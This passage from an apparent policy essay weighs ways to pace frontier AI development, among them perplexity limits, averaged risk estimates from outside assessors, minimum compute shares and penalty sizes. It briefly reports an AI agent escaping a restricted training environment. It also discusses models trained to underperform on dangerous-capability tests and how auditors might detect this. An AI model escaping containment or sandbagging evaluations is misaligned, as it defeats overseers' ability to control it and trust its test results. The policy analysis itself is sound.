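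Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. Perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text, so it misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

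Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among open weight models, which anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved on a broad index of abilities about half as fast as the best ones overall. If this also holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and a model that would otherwise be a year away would arrive in about two. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially if companies can improve their models only in ways the limit doesn't cover.

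Perplexity might still be a better measure than the number of operations used in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who makes this point because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. But a limit based on perplexity, like one based on a capability scale, would be no looser for a company with better safeguards.

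### Who estimates the risk

The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside organisations employee-level access to each AI company. Each organisation would estimate the company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company. METR already publishes risk reports based on information from AI companies, but the report that the AI Futures Project cites contains no numerical estimates.

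A year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the assessors with lower risk estimates were right. If three companies each had a risk of 1% a month, the chance of such a year would still be 70%. If each had a risk of 0.1% a month, it would be 96%.

Assessors also need to agree on what they are estimating. The AI Futures Project considers dating a takeover from when a billion people are dead, or from the much earlier point when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centres. An assessor who uses the later point could report a lower risk for the same month, even if the outcome was already beyond anyone's control.

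Averaging protects against only some pressure. Suppose five assessors with equal weights honestly think a company's risk is 2%. If the company persuades two to say 0.1%, the average is 1.24%, still above the ceiling. If it persuades three, the average is 0.86% and the company passes.

An average also makes political abuse easier. If four assessors say 0.5% and a fifth, under pressure from the government, says 5%, the average is 1.4% and the company has to slow down. Using the median would prevent this, because one extreme answer can't change it much. But if the fifth assessor is honest and has noticed something the others missed, using the median would discard that warning too.

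A company could also train its models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it trained models to do badly.

Minimum shares of computing power are harder to abuse than risk ceilings because they apply equally to every company, and bribery is easier to expose when compliance depends on how many chips were used for each purpose. A biased assessor who estimates risk can always claim to have made an honest judgement. A badly run risk ceiling could also displace simpler rules that would have worked.

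Suppose either rule costs $3 trillion and the probability of catastrophe is 5%. A ceiling removes 47% of the danger if it is run honestly, but causes no delay and gives no protection if the companies have captured it. Minimum shares remove 30%. The ceiling is the better choice only if it has at least a 62% chance of being run honestly. That seems optimistic for a new institution whose estimates nobody can check against experience, so I would start with minimum shares and use risk estimates only to tighten them. The AI Futures Project similarly recommends testing a safety share of 5–20% and the system for auditing it before either is urgently needed.

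### Karpf's objection to company-led pacing

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei published the September essay. Karpf notes in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay the share sale.

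Karpf also rejects the comparison between METR's evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors can change what a bank does because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem but can't make the company fix it.

This objection is strong against voluntary pacing but weaker against Amodei's November proposals, which ask for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei now warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Stanton thinks Congress may be more willing to act once Democrats take control in January, although the White House may resist. OpenAI also wants common rules, because a company that slows down alone can fall behind. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a real cost, after an AI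 agent escaped from a restricted training environment.

Applying the same rules to every company doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A speed limit can help the leading company stay ahead, so Anthropic could benefit from one even if it is justified. Companies should therefore supply evidence about the danger, but should not choose the assessors or set the limit.

The penalties would also have to be much larger than those in existing state laws. If exceeding the ceiling for a month were worth $10 billion to a company, and auditors had an even chance of catching it, the fine would have to be more than $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The maximum under California's reporting law is $1 million per violation. Even a $20 billion fine might not deter a company that would rather risk bankruptcy than lose the race, so the government would need the power to stop its training runs.
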